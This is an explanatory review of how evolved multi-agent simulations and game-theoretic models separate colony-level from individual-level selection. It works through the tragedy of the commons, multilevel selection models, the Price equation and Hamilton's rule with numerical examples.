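# Colony-level and individual-level optimisation in evolved multi-agent simulations

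## The shared-resource problem and the two levels of optimisation

An evolved multi-agent simulation is a computer model in which many simple programs, called agents, share an environment and pass their rules of behaviour to their offspring with small random changes. Rules that leave more copies become common, and the rest die out. Biologists, economists and computer scientists use these models to study cooperation because the agents sometimes evolve behaviour that serves the whole colony, the set of agents that live, compete and interact together. For example, agents may breed less than they could, or not at all. This restraint needs explaining because the same process readily produces populations that breed until they have eaten their own food supply.

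### A small world where food regrows

*Towards Eusociality Using an Inverse Agent Based Model* (Stevenson, 2022) describes a simple world on a grid of 50 by 50 cells whose edges wrap around. Each cell holds at most four units of food and regrows one unit per cycle. On its turn, an agent looks up to six cells along its row and column, moves to the cell with the most food, choosing the nearest if several tie, then harvests the food there and uses three units to stay alive. An agent with no food left dies. A survivor that is old enough has a chance to place one offspring in an empty neighbouring cell.

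In the baseline version, every agent forages the same way, but each inherits four settings from its parent, with occasional copying errors. These settings, its heritable rules, are how often an attempt to breed fails, the age at first breeding, the energy a birth uses, and whether the agent avoids crowds. An agent's fitness is the number of copies of these rules it leaves behind.

Selection depends on relative fitness, not on how well the population as a whole is doing. Suppose that ninety agents carry a slow-breeding rule and ten carry a fast one, and that each slow agent leaves an average of 1.0 agents to the next cycle and each fast agent 1.2. The fast rule's share of the population rises to about 41 per cent after ten cycles and about 81 per cent after twenty. If food runs short and the averages drop to 0.5 and 0.6, the population collapses, but the fast rule gains share at the same pace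 because the ratio between the two averages has not changed.

When Stevenson let the four settings evolve, the agents that took over bred with the fewest failures, at the lowest cost and at the earliest age above zero. Breeding at age zero lost out because the newborns crowded one another. The evolved settings come close to the fastest growth the world permits. The resulting population had almost no food in reserve and very short lifespans, and it often went extinct.

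The population crashes because it eats food faster than the grid regrows it. The grid regrows at most 2,500 units per cycle and each agent burns three, so the carrying capacity, the population that regrowth can support, is about 833. A fast-breeding population can exceed this for a while by eating the food already on the grid, which holds 10,000 units when full. But 1,500 agents burn 4,500 units per cycle, at least 2,000 more than the grid regrows, so even a full grid would last them at most five cycles.

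Speed of breeding does further damage of its own. The textbook equation for growth with limited food, in its step-by-step form, is

N(next) = N + rN(1 − N/K)

where N is the population, K the carrying capacity and r the intrinsic growth rate, the rate at which the population would grow if food were no limit. Take K as 833 and start from 600 agents. With r at 0.5 the population climbs through 684, 745 and 784 and settles near 833. With r at 2.5 it jumps to 1,020, falls to 449, rebounds to 966 and goes on swinging. Above roughly 2.57 the swings lose any regular pattern, and a population that keeps dropping to low numbers will sooner or later drop to none. Stevenson's grid behaves like a version of this equation with a time delay. Selection among individuals pushes r upward, into the range where the colony is least safe.

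### The tragedy of the commons

A well-known human counterpart of this pattern is the tragedy of the commons, in which each user gains by taking more of a shared resource and together the users ruin it. *Tragedy of Freedom in a Commons*, an excerpt from Garrett Hardin's 1968 essay, illustrates it with a pasture open to every herdsman, an example from an 1833 pamphlet by William Forster Lloyd. A herdsman who adds one animal keeps all the proceeds, a gain of nearly +1, but bears only a fraction of the harm that the extra grazing does to everybody's cattle. So he keeps adding animals, and so does everyone else. If we treat the gain as 1 and n herdsmen share the total damage c equally, adding an animal benefits its owner whenever c/n is below 1, while the group loses whenever c is above 1. With ten herdsmen, any animal that does between 1 and 10 units of damage is worth adding for its owner but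 bad for the group.

Hardin thought ruin was certain as long as access stayed free. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom spent much of her career showing that real users often escape it. In *Revisiting the Commons* (1999), Ostrom, Burger and colleagues concluded that such tragedies are "real, but not inevitable". They distinguished open access, where nobody can be excluded, from group property, where a known set of users can exclude others and make rules. One of their examples is the grassland where Russia, China and Mongolia meet. Mongolia let herders keep their traditional group property and seasonal movements, and about a tenth of its pasture had degraded. More than a third had degraded in the Chinese part, where the state had first collectivised the herders and later divided the land among households, and about three-quarters had degraded in the Russian part, under state collectives.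 A comparison of three countries cannot isolate the effect of property rules, but it is evidence against the idea that shared land is always ruined.

Unlike Ostrom's herders, the agents on Stevenson's grid cannot talk, watch each other or punish a cheat. In *The Tragedy of the Commons in Evolutionary Biology*, Rankin, Bargum and Kokko (2007) examine the problem without negotiation and distinguish two degrees of it. In a collapsing tragedy the resource disappears. Their example is the Cape honey bee, whose workers can stop helping and lay their own eggs until the colony fails. In a component tragedy the group survives but does worse than it would if its members had identical interests. In *Melipona* bees, for example, more females become queens than the colony can use, though not all females do. Stevenson's baseline population shows the component kind while it survives at subsistence level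 and the collapsing kind in the runs that end in extinction.

Rankin and colleagues also list ways to avoid the tragedy without negotiation. Relatives may interact mainly with one another, so that a greedy agent harms others that carry copies of its own rules. Some insect workers eat the eggs that other workers lay. Extra food may bring an individual less and less benefit. Or restraint, meaning taking or breeding less than the agent could at that moment, may benefit the individual that shows it, in which case, they point out, there was no tragedy to begin with. Seeing agents hold back and the colony prosper therefore isn't enough to show whether any agent gave anything up.

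### Who does the selecting

Selection in a simulation can be imposed by the experimenter or arise within the model. With imposed selection, which Stevenson calls "exogenous", the experimenter runs the model, computes a score and uses it to pick the parents of the next generation. Stevenson includes contests in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players choose again and again whether to cooperate or to exploit each other. The category also covers methods that breed candidate rules until a simulated society matches real data. With endogenous selection, for which Stevenson borrows the phrase "struggle to survive", nobody computes a score. Agents that find food, live and breed leave copies, the others do not, and an observer can measure fitness afterwards. The regrowing-food world and its ancestor Sugarscape, a model by Joshua Epstein and Robert Axtell, both use endogenous selection.

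Endogenous and imposed selection can each favour either individuals or groups. An experimenter can score single agents as easily as whole colonies, and a simulation without scores can still contain many colonies, some of which die out while others found new ones.

### Two meanings of "adaptive system"

The evolutionary biologist David Sloan Wilson argued in *Two Meanings of Complex Adaptive Systems* (2016) that the phrase "complex adaptive systems", which researchers often apply to ant colonies, markets and ecosystems, conflates two different things. A CAS1 is adaptive as a whole, like a brain, an immune system or a social insect colony. A CAS2 is made up of agents that each follow an adaptive strategy, like an ecosystem of many species. The parts of a CAS2 can be highly adapted while the whole works badly. In the baseline grid world, for example, selection tuned every agent for breeding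 and the colony kept crashing. CAS1 corresponds to colony-level optimisation, in which selection shapes behaviour as if the colony were maximising its reproductive success. CAS2 corresponds to individual-level optimisation, in which selection shapes behaviour as if each agent were maximising its own.

Wilson argues that a system becomes a CAS1 only if selection acts on the system as a whole, and that selection below that level tends to undo the result. *Williams' Rule and Its Relevance for Positive Change Efforts* (Wilson, 2024) contrasts two natural cases. Beaver dams change nutrient cycles and the number of species in a valley, but these changes are probably by-products of flooding that protects beavers from predators. Among the mites that ride on carrion beetles, the fastest breeders gain an advantage over the other mites on the same beetle, but a community that harms its beetle sends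 out fewer mites, so whole communities also compete. Wilson does not accept a benefit to the system as sufficient evidence of higher-level selection, and he places the burden on whoever claims such selection to identify the process.

Selection can act within and between groups at the same time. Wilson's student Omar Eldakar put water striders, insects that skate on ponds, into groups of six males and six females. Aggressive males out-mated passive ones in every mixed group, but groups of mostly passive males produced more young because the females could feed and lay eggs undisturbed. Together, these pressures keep both types of male in the population, although the groups would do best with only passive males. The Price equation, an accounting identity, can divide the effect of selection into between-group and within-group parts.

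Wilson judges an act by how the agent fares relative to its colony-mates, which complicates the interpretation of simulations. If an agent spends one unit of food on an act that brings two units to every member of its colony, itself included, it gains one unit overall and its colony-mates gain two. Because the agent has lost ground relative to its neighbours, Wilson calls the act altruistic and attributes its spread to selection between groups. Someone who compares the agent with what it would have had by doing nothing would call the same result an individual gain. The two descriptions differ only in terminology, but the presence of other colonies affects whether the act spreads. If many colonies contribute to one common population, it can spread even when agents join colonies at random. In a single colony of fixed size, it is selected against because the agent's only rivals are the neighbours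 who gained more.

### The dispute over Wynne-Edwards

Biologists debated this problem long before they had simulations. In a 1962 book, the zoologist V. C. Wynne-Edwards proposed that animals limit their own numbers. He argued that their displays reveal how crowded the population is, and that they avoid starvation by breeding less when it is dense. *Population Control in Animals*, published in Scientific American in 1964, brought the hypothesis to a wide audience. Wynne-Edwards recognised that such restraint could not evolve by benefiting the individuals that showed it, so he attributed it to selection between groups, in which populations without restraint would destroy their food and die out.

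Critics replied that cheats would spread. In a population of restrained breeders, an animal that ignores the displays leaves more young, and its descendants take over long before the population starves. In *Group Selection and Kin Selection*, John Maynard Smith (1964) used a small model to examine how far selection between groups could offset this. Prosocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection 8 Anatomy of a Model* describes the model. A single fertilised female mouse founds a colony in each haystack, her descendants breed there for several generations, and then all the mice disperse, mate across the whole population and start again. Aggressive mice displace docile ones within a haystack but slow the colony's growth.

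The female and her mate carry four copies of the gene between them. If half of all copies in the population are docile, only one haystack in sixteen starts with four docile copies. Maynard Smith assumed that a single aggressive copy was enough for aggression to take over the haystack completely before the mice left. An all-docile haystack would then have to send out fifteen times as many mice as any other to keep the docile gene at one half. Prosocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection 9 Anatomy of a Model Continued* identifies this step as the biased one. The criticism is fair, because the model makes docility as disadvantageous within a group as it could be. Maynard Smith never held that group selection was impossible. In a 1997 interview, Web of Stories' *The first idea of population regulation by group selection*, he recalled finding that it can work if groups are very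 uniform inside and differ from one another, which in his model required a single founding mother. The members of such a group are close relatives, and the Oxford circle around him coined "kin selection" to distinguish W. D. Hamilton's idea about the effect of relatedness, which they accepted, from Wynne-Edwards's idea, which they rejected.

George C. Williams made the broader case in *Adaptation and Natural Selection* (1966). Wilson finds in the book a theoretical claim, that adaptations of groups require selection between groups, and an empirical claim, that such selection is nearly always too weak to matter. He holds that only the theoretical claim has survived. Wilson is not neutral, having defended group selection during the decades when most of his colleagues dismissed it, but even Williams later changed his mind about particular traits, including the virulence of diseases. *The Evolution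 of Reproductive Restraint Through Social Communication* also partly revives Wynne-Edwards's own mechanism, with a simulation in which predators evolved to breed less in response to a signal of overcrowding.

### What "without explicit incentives" means

When researchers report that group-serving behaviour evolved without explicit incentives, they should mean that no line of the program attaches a reward, punishment or score to helping the group. Actions still have consequences. An agent that finds no food starves, and giving birth may use five units of the parent's energy. That energy loss is not an incentive to spare the colony, because it is the same however much food is left on the grid. A penalty for grazing a depleted cell would be an explicit incentive.

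An experimenter can meet this definition and still select strongly for the good of the group, by choosing which colonies reproduce. The animal breeder William Muir did so with laying hens housed in groups, in work that Wilson describes. In one line he bred from the most productive hen in each group. She tended to be the worst bully, and after five generations the hens were plucking and killing each other and egg production had plummeted. In the other line he bred from all the hens in the most productive groups, and production rose by 160 per cent over the same number of generations. Muir never gave the hens in the second line extra food for leaving their neighbours alone. The pressure towards docility came from his choice of which hens to breed, and a programmer who ranks simulated colonies by their total food and copies the best ones applies the same kind of pressure.

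## What game-theoretic models optimise, and what changes when groups compete

Most mathematical work on cooperation uses evolutionary games rather than simulated worlds that contain food. An evolutionary game has a list of fixed strategies, a table or formula that gives each strategy's payoff, and a copying rule that makes strategies with higher payoffs more common. Each agent inherits a strategy, such as "give" or "withhold", and follows it without reasoning or choosing.

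Because the copying rule compares individuals, a one-shot game in a single well-mixed population can represent only individual-level optimisation. Game theorists have also built models in which whole groups compete, and in some of these, selection favours strategies that lose inside every group.

### A public goods game with ten players

Suppose ten players, drawn at random from a large population, can each put one unit into a common pot. The pot triples, and all ten share it equally whether they gave or not. If everybody gives, each player gets back 3, a net gain of 2. If nobody gives, everybody gets 0. But each unit returns only 0.3 to the player who gave it, so giving leaves a player 0.7 worse off than withholding, whatever the others do. If six of the other nine give, for example, a player who also gives gains 1.1 and one who withholds gains 1.8.

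Let x be the fraction of givers in the population. A player's nine partners then include 9x givers on average, each worth 0.3, so a withholder earns 2.7x and a giver earns 2.7x − 0.7. The standard copying rule is the replicator equation, which Cooney, Levin and colleagues (2022), in *Evolutionary Dynamics Within and Among Competing Groups*, write as

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(π_C − π_D)

where π_C is the payoff of cooperators (here the givers) and π_D that of defectors (the withholders). The factor x(1 − x) is there because the mix can change only while both types are present. The same equation can describe agents that breed or people who imitate one another. For the ten-player game it becomes

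dx/dt = −0.7x(1 − x)

If givers start as 90 per cent of the population, their share falls to about 21 per cent by time 5 and below 1 per cent by time 10. The average payoff, 2x, falls from 1.8 to 0.43 and then almost to zero. At any given time withholders earn more than givers, but everybody ends up earning less than the givers did at the start.

The equation includes only the difference between the two payoffs, so adding five units to everyone's payoff, or taking five away, would not change how the strategies spread. As with the fast and slow breeders in the previous section, the colony's welfare has no influence on which strategy spreads.

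### What the modeller fixes

In this game the modeller chose the cost, the multiplier, the two strategies and the copying rule. In an ecological simulation such as Stevenson's grid, the modeller writes only the rules for food, movement and energy. The value of slow breeding then depends on how much food the neighbours have left.

| | Evolutionary game | Ecological simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Payoffs | The modeller writes them down | They follow from food found, energy used and offspring raised |
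| Strategies | Usually a short fixed list | Inherited settings or programs, which may vary widely |
| Copying | A formula turns payoff into growth | Agents that stay alive and find enough food breed |
| Population size | Often constant | Rises and falls with the food supply |
| Who meets whom | A matching rule | Depends on movement and place of birth |

Many models fall between the two columns. *Cooperation, Defection, and the Commons* (Vasellini, Cecconi and Vilone, 2026) analyses a simulation of the ancient African civilisation of Aksum, built on Sugarscape. Its agents gather food, burn two units per step, breed when they have stored enough, and die. The simulation also includes a public goods game in which givers donate a tenth of their food. If the donations around a settlement reach a threshold, the nearby land becomes more fertile for a while. The population peaked at around 3,200 agents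 with the game and 2,400 without it, then settled at about 2,100 in both cases.

Vasellini and colleagues reproduced this pattern with three equations, one each for givers, withholders and the carrying capacity. Before accounting for crowding, which slows both types equally, givers multiply by 2.860 per step and withholders by 2.995. The ratio of givers to withholders therefore shrinks by 4.5 per cent per step, whatever the state of the land. If givers start at 98 per cent of the population, they lose their majority after about 90 steps. Until then the carrying capacity climbs to roughly 1.3 times its baseline, and afterwards it decays.

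So adding food, births and deaths to a model does not necessarily change what selection favours. The improved land fed withholders as well as givers, and the outcome matched the replicator equation's prediction.

### Repeated play and clustering

Giving can survive in a single population if the benefits return to givers often enough, and repeated play is one way to achieve this. Suppose that in a two-player game, giving costs 1 and brings the partner 3, and that each round is followed by another with probability w. A player using "tit for tat" gives in the first round and then copies the partner's last move. Two such players each earn 2 per round, or 2/(1 − w) in total on average. A player who never gives earns 3 in the first round against tit for tat and nothing after that. Against a tit-for-tat partner, tit for tat therefore earns more than never giving when w is above one third. Nowak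 (2006), in *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation*, gives the general condition as w > c/b, where b is the benefit to the partner and c is the cost to the giver.

With w at 0.9, tit-for-tat totals 20 against a tit-for-tat player, and permanent withholding totals 3. But tit-for-tat loses 1 against a permanent withholder, so in a randomly mixing population it spreads only if more than one player in eighteen already uses it, and withholding remains stable below that share.

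Reciprocity also gets harder in larger groups, because a player cannot withhold from one cheat without withholding from everybody. But *Altruism can proliferate through group/kin selection despite high random gene flow* (2012) analyses repeated public goods games in groups linked by migration, with altruists that give or withhold according to the results of earlier rounds. These altruists can spread even when groups are large, selection is weak and the migration rate is well above one over the group size. The paper attributes the common belief that altruism needs tiny, isolated groups partly to researchers' reliance on linear games like the ten-player one above.

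Clustering can favour giving even when agents have no memory. In a simple example, agents sit on a ring and each plays with its two neighbours. For each neighbour, a giver loses c = 1 and the neighbour gains b = 3. Where a stretch of givers meets a stretch of withholders, the last giver earns 1 and the first withholder earns 3. Givers further inside their stretch earn 4, and withholders further inside theirs earn 0. When a random agent dies, its two neighbours compete for the empty site, and the one with the higher payoff is more likely to win. If the last giver dies, a giver with 4 competes against a withholder with 3. If the first withholder dies, a giver with 1 competes against a withholder with 0. The giver is more likely to win both times, although the withholder at the border earns three times as much as the giver beside it. On this ring, giving tends to spread when b/c is above 2.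 Nowak's general condition for networks is that b/c must exceed k, the number of neighbours.

The order of events matters a great deal. Suppose instead that the agents with the highest payoffs on the whole ring breed first and their offspring replace a random neighbour. The offspring of high-payoff givers inside the stretch then mostly replace other givers, which adds no givers, and at the border the withholder out-breeds the giver. *Evolution of cooperation in spatially structured group-selection models* (Ispolatov, Simon and Doebeli, 2026) explains that cooperation fails because cooperators cannot export it to the rest of the system.

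Repetition and clustering change who receives the gifts. Selection still depends on individual payoff, since the strategy that spreads is the one whose holders do better in the contests that decide who leaves copies. In the ten-player game, suppose the probability that a partner is a giver is higher by r for givers than for withholders. Each giver then gains an extra 2.7r, and giving wins once r exceeds 0.7/2.7, or about 0.26, which is Hamilton's rule applied to this game.

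### Adding competition between groups

Cooney and colleagues extended the replicator equation to many large groups, each with its own fraction of givers. Within every group, withholders gain on givers as before. At the same time, groups with a high average payoff replace groups with a low one. A parameter λ sets the strength of this second process relative to the first. Giving survives in the long run if λ is above

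λ* = θ × (π_D(1) − π_C(1)) / (G(1) − G(0))

The numerator includes the advantage of a lone withholder in a group of givers. The denominator is how much higher the average payoff, G, is in an all-giver group than in an all-withholder group. θ is larger when fewer groups start close to full giving, and equals 1 when the groups' starting fractions of givers are spread evenly between 0 and 1. These starting conditions have a lasting effect because the equation contains no mutation or chance drift that could produce new groups of givers.

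For the ten-player game with θ at 1, the threshold for λ is 0.7/2, or 0.35. Below it, every group ends up withholding and the average payoff is 0. Above it, the average payoff settles at 2 − 0.7/λ, which is 1 when λ is 0.7 and 1.9 when λ is 7. At every value of λ, giving becomes less common within each mixed group. The general claim that games optimise only individuals is therefore false.

Even so, competition between groups does not guarantee what is best for the group. Suppose that when two givers meet in the two-player game, each loses 1.5 through duplicated effort. A group's average payoff is then 2x − 1.5x², where x is the share of members who give. This peaks at 0.67 when two thirds give and is only 0.5 when all do. Cooney and colleagues prove that the long-run average can never exceed the all-giver payoff, here 0.5, however strong the competition between groups. They call this the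 "shadow of lower-level selection".

### Traulsen and Nowak's splitting groups

Cooney and colleagues assume that groups with higher payoffs replace those with lower payoffs. In *Evolution of cooperation by multilevel selection* (2006), Arne Traulsen and Martin Nowak instead derive competition between groups from individual births. The population has m groups of at most n members. Members play a game in which giving lowers the giver's payoff by c and raises the partner's by b, and those with higher payoffs are more likely to reproduce. Offspring join their parent's group. When a group outgrows its limit, usually one random member dies. Occasionally the group instead splits in two, with its members divided at random, and the new group replaces another chosen at random. Groups of givers grow faster without any built-in bonus, so they reach the limit and split more often.

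The well-known result is that selection favours cooperation if

b/c > 1 + n/m

This holds when selection is weak, meaning that payoffs only slightly change the chance of breeding, and when groups rarely split. Because splits are rare, every group has time to become all givers or all withholders before it next divides. A lone giver's descendants must therefore first take over their own group, and that group must then take over the population.

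Within the group, the giver's handicap is proportional to (n − 1)c + b. The extra b arises because a withholder can receive from every giver in the group, whereas a giver cannot receive from itself. Between groups, the advantage is proportional to (m − 1)(b − c). The advantage exceeds the handicap when b/c > 1 + n/(m − 2), which is close to the published rule when there are many groups. Competition within groups, which givers tend to lose, lasts longer when groups are larger, while having more groups prolongs the competition between them, which givers tend to win.

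With n = 10 and m = 10, the short rule requires b/c above 2 and the longer one above 2.25, so the approximation is not very good with only ten groups. With n = 10 and m = 100, both require b/c above about 1.1. "Favours" here means only that a single giver's descendants are more likely to take over than a newcomer's would be if payoffs made no difference. In a population of ten groups of ten, that baseline chance is 1 in 100.

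Groups disappear at random, so a badly performing group is no more likely to disappear than a good one. *Promotion of Cooperation by Selective Group Extinction* (2016) extends the model by making extinction selective, which introduces direct competition between groups. Traulsen and Nowak presented group selection as a process distinct from kin selection. Lehmann, Keller and colleagues (2007), in *Group selection and kin selection: Two concepts but one process*, replied that kin selection theory yields all the same results. Their case is strong for this model, because groups that form by splitting and take in few or no migrants are made up of close relatives.

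### What groups compete over

Competition between groups helps givers only if generous groups win. Ispolatov and colleagues built a model in which, by default, they lose. Groups of about 100 agents sit on a ring, and each group plays against its two neighbours, using its members' average generosity as its move. With x for a group's average generosity, the payoff of group i is

P_i = B(x_{i−1} + x_{i+1})/2 − C x_i

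so a generous group pays the cost C while its rivals collect the benefit B. If groups met at random, selection would work against generosity at both levels.

Cooperation still persisted in their simulations when selection between groups was local and strong enough relative to selection within them. As with the ring of individuals above, cooperation was sustained by choosing a group at random and using its neighbours' payoffs to determine the replacement. Selecting the best or worst group on the whole ring was not essential.

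Food and territory can tie a group's success more directly to its members' generosity. *The Evolution of Tribalism* (Seltzer, 2019) simulates herders who inherit a tendency to share with their own tribe. A tribe's average tendency determines its cohesion, and cohesive tribes can drive others away from wells. Scarcity increased conflict between tribes, especially when the resource was concentrated in a few places. It also strengthened selection for cooperation within tribes, even where the most altruistic warriors died more often. In this model, cooperation within tribes evolved alongside aggression towards outsiders.

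### Hostility between colonies of queenless ants

The ant *Pristomyrmex punctatus* has no queens. Its ordinary workers are small, reproduce when young and go out to work when old. A larger type, the cheaters, also reproduces but does no other work. *Hostility prevents the tragedy of the commons in metapopulation with asymmetric migration* (Bairagya and Chakraborty, 2023) models such workers and cheaters in a metapopulation, a set of colonies linked by migration. Most of the analysis concerns two colonies.

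A worker gains 1 from meeting another worker and loses 0.01 from meeting a cheater. A cheater gains 1.5 from meeting a worker and 0 from meeting another cheater. These payoffs set birth rates, and deaths rise with crowding, so a colony of only workers levels off at 10,000 ants. In an isolated colony, the cheaters displace the workers, have no one left to exploit, and die out, the kind of outcome Rankin and colleagues call a collapsing tragedy.

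Migration changes the outcome because cheaters travel more. Field estimates put their migration rate at around 0.01 per generation, against 0.00001 for workers. Residents kill a fraction h of the arrivals, so an ant's extra risk of death is h times its migration rate. The difference in this risk between cheaters and workers is

ν = h(μ_D − μ_C)

where μ_D and μ_C are the two migration rates. If the colonies are alike, ν acts as a tax on cheating. The cheater's advantage is only 0.01 in a colony with almost no workers, but 0.5 in a colony with almost no cheaters. A tax between these values produces a stable mixture in which workers make up (ν − 0.01)/0.49 of the colony, or 18 per cent when ν is 0.1. A tax above 0.5 leaves only workers. If both types migrate equally often, ν is zero and the colonies die out however hostile they are.

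The model fits the real ants less closely than the paper suggests. At the estimated migration rates, even killing every arrival puts ν just below 0.01, so extinction remains a stable outcome. Bairagya and Chakraborty find that two unequal colonies can survive in this range, but whether they do depends on the starting numbers. The field estimates give only orders of magnitude, so the real ants' ν could be above or below 0.01.

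Bairagya and Chakraborty also compared ways of directing hostility, using five colonies on a ring with one arrival in ten coming from far away. Colonies that killed 75 per cent of neighbours and 50 per cent of distant strangers survived at lower rates of cheater migration than colonies that did the reverse. They attribute this to the first arrangement killing more arrivals on average, 72.5 per cent against 52.5 per cent. The result is therefore evidence that more hostility helps, but not that it helps to direct a given amount of hostility at neighbours.

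Workers persist in this model because travelling kills more cheaters. Selection between colonies does not explain this main result, because the two colonies are identical in the stable mixture and selection has no difference to act on. The modellers also chose the hostility and migration rates, so the model can explain how hostility protects a colony but not how the ants came to be hostile.

### Groups with different institutions

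*Cultural multilevel selection of institutions for sustainable social metabolism* (Zandee, Waring and Ringsmuth, 2026) replaces the payoff table with a simulation that starts with 500 agents in ten differently coloured clusters on a grid of 41 by 41 patches. Agents harvest, burn energy, fight, move, breed and age. They may also copy the traits of a heavier neighbour, so rules can spread by imitation as well as by birth.

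One inherited trait determines how much an agent harvests. Restrained agents stop at the maximum sustainable yield, the most that regrowth can replace, and unrestrained agents harvest as much as they physically can. Other traits determine whether an agent attacks nobody, everybody or only agents of other colours, and whether it shares its patch with everybody, nobody or only agents of its own colour. Agents may also monitor the neighbours they share with and exclude any whose harvesting strategy differs from their own. These options represent three of the principles that Ostrom identified in long-lasting commons: clear boundaries for the users, clear boundaries for the resource, and monitoring.

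The experiment varied only how food was supplied. In one condition food grew separately on each patch, and in the other all agents drew on a single global pool of the same total capacity. With the global pool, unrestrained harvesting spread and every run ended in collapse, on average at step 123. With local food, 98 per cent of runs lasted the full 1,000 steps. Even with local food, the population's total mass peaked at around step 25 and fell to an average of 40 per cent of that peak by step 100, as over-harvesters exhausted their surroundings and died. Restrained survivors slowly expanded as food spread back into the empty land, and restraint was dominant by about step 300. Defence against other colours, sharing within a colour and monitoring also became the most common strategies.

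Zandee and colleagues used the Price equation to divide selection on restraint into a group part and an individual part. With local food, during the first half of the run, the group part favoured restraint in 96 per cent of intervals and the individual part in only 12 per cent. With the global pool, the group part opposed restraint in 71 per cent of intervals and the individual part in 78 per cent. A group that spares a global pool leaves more for its rivals, whereas a group that ruins its own land suffers most of the damage itself, which is also the situation of Wilson's beetle mites.

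The division into group and individual parts depends on counting all agents of one colour as a group. There are only ten colours and mutation can change an agent's colour, so agents in unconnected places may be counted as one group. The modellers also supplied restraint and monitoring as ready-made options, gave agents perfect information about their neighbours, and placed them in clusters from the start. Selection acted only on these options, so this is a weaker result than if the rules had evolved from scratch, although nothing in the program directly rewarded agents for choosing well.

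### Changing the payoffs instead

An incentive model can produce cooperation without repetition, clustering or groups. If the modeller fines each withholder f in the ten-player game, the replicator equation becomes dx/dt = (f − 0.7)x(1 − x), and giving spreads when f is above 0.7.

Cao, Hua and Liu (2026), in *Proactive Incentive Regulation in Multi-Agent Systems with Environmental Feedback*, compared a fine that applies when a shared resource is abundant with one that applies when it is scarce, to find out which works better. In their model, the resource recovers when enough agents cooperate and declines when too few do, and the payoffs shift with its state.

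Suppose a lone defector among cooperators gains something extra while the resource is abundant. A fine larger than that gain, imposed during abundance, makes full cooperation with a full resource stable. Collapse also remains stable, because the fine lapses as the resource runs out, so the outcome depends on where the population starts. A fine imposed only during scarcity cannot secure full cooperation with a full resource, because it is not in force when the first defectors appear. It can instead lead to cycles, or to partial cooperation with a badly depleted resource.

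In this model the fine comes from outside the population, and no agent gives up anything to enforce it. Zandee's monitors had to spread through their own survival, breeding and imitation, whereas Cao's fines work from the first step because the modeller built them in. The result is useful to a regulator deciding when to intervene, but it cannot show whether agents would evolve restraint without a regulator.

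## Measuring selection within and between colonies

Restraint can spread through a population even when restrained agents do worse than their colony-mates, as long as restrained colonies grow fast enough to make up for it. The Price equation measures these two effects separately. George Price published it in 1970 and extended it to groups in 1972.

### The two-level Price equation

Suppose that every agent is either restrained or unrestrained and that offspring always inherit their parent's type. Over one generation, the restrained share of the whole population, P, changes by

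ΔP = Cov(w_i, p_i) + E[Cov(w_ij, z_ij)]

- i is the number of the colony, and j is the number of the agent within it.
- z_ij is 1 if agent j of colony i is restrained and 0 if it is not.
- p_i is the average of z_ij in colony i, which is the colony's restrained share.
- w_ij is the agent's relative fitness, its expected number of offspring divided by the population average.
- w_i is the average of w_ij in colony i.
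- Cov is covariance, the average product of two quantities' distances from their own averages. It is positive when the two tend to be high together.
- E is the average over colonies.

The first term compares colonies with one another and measures between-colony selection. The second compares agents with their own colony-mates and measures within-colony selection.

In a hypothetical example, two colonies have ten agents each, with eight restrained agents in one and two in the other. Each restrained agent leaves 1 + 2p offspring on average and each unrestrained agent leaves 1.5 + 2p, where p is the proportion of restrained agents in the colony. Both types leave more offspring in the colony with more restrained agents, but within each colony unrestrained agents leave more than restrained ones.

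| | Colony A | Colony B | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrained share at the start | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.500 |
| Offspring per restrained agent | 2.6 | 1.4 | 2.36 |
| Offspring per unrestrained agent | 3.1 | 1.9 | 2.14 |
| Restrained offspring | 20.8 | 2.8 | 23.6 |
| All offspring | 27.0 | 18.0 | 45.0 |
| Restrained share afterwards | 0.77 | 0.16 | 0.524 |

The share of restrained agents falls within both colonies but rises in the population as a whole, because most restrained agents live in the colony that grows faster. This is an example of Simpson's paradox.

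The average agent leaves 2.25 offspring, so the colonies' relative fitnesses are 2.7/2.25 = 1.2 and 1.8/2.25 = 0.8. Each colony's relative fitness differs from the average of 1 by 0.2, and its share of restrained agents differs from the average of 0.5 by 0.3 in the same direction. The between-colony part is therefore 0.2 × 0.3 = +0.060. Within each colony, a restrained agent's relative fitness is 0.5/2.25 = 0.222 lower than an unrestrained agent's. Multiplying this gap by the shares of the two types, 0.8 and 0.2, gives a within-colony part of −0.036. The two parts add up to +0.024, the change shown in the table.

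The within-colony and between-colony parts both have to be divided by the population's average fitness. If we divided by each colony's own average instead, the within-colony part would be −0.037 and the sum would be slightly wrong. Larger colonies also have to count for more when sizes differ. Zandee and colleagues followed both rules when they measured selection on restraint among their coloured groups.

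Copying errors add a third term, E(w_ij Δz_ij), where Δz_ij is the average difference in z between an agent's offspring and the agent. If 5 per cent of restrained agents' offspring were unrestrained, with no errors the other way, this term would be −0.026 and would cancel the whole gain from selection.

### What the equation leaves open

The equation covers a single generation. If the two colonies keep growing separately under the same rules, the restrained share rises to 0.57 by the fourth generation, then falls below one half by the seventh. By then colony A makes up 95 per cent of the population, so selection between colonies has little effect, while unrestrained agents continue to increase their share within A. Restraint lasts only if some process keeps producing colonies that differ, such as when one or a few agents found each new colony.

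*Towards a mechanistic foundation of evolutionary theory* (2017) argues that the Price equation is bookkeeping for individual organisms and does not describe multilevel processes. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, agrees that the equation predicts nothing without a model of how agents live and breed, but values it as a general definition of selection. The objection is a good reason not to use the equation for forecasting, but it matters less when analysing a finished simulation, because the program can record every birth.

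The result also depends on what we count. Suppose colony A's 27 offspring stay together and colony B's 18 split into two colonies of nine. A is fitter if we count agents, but B is fitter if we count daughter colonies. Biologists call the first approach multilevel selection 1 and the second multilevel selection 2. *Emergent multilevel selection in a simple spatial model of the evolution of altruism* (2022) uses both to study altruists that form colonies. Selection within those colonies tended to work against altruism, so altruism could persist only if selection between them favoured it.

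### Hamilton's rule

Hamilton's rule divides up the same change according to who bears the cost and who gets the benefit. It states that selection favours a costly helpful act if

RB > C

where C is the actor's cost, B is the total benefit to others and R is the relatedness between the actor and those others. For a trait that agents either have or lack, R is the chance that a colony-mate of a restrained agent is restrained, minus the same chance for a colony-mate of an unrestrained agent. It is 1 if every colony contains only one type and 0 if agents of both types meet restrained agents equally often. It can also be negative.

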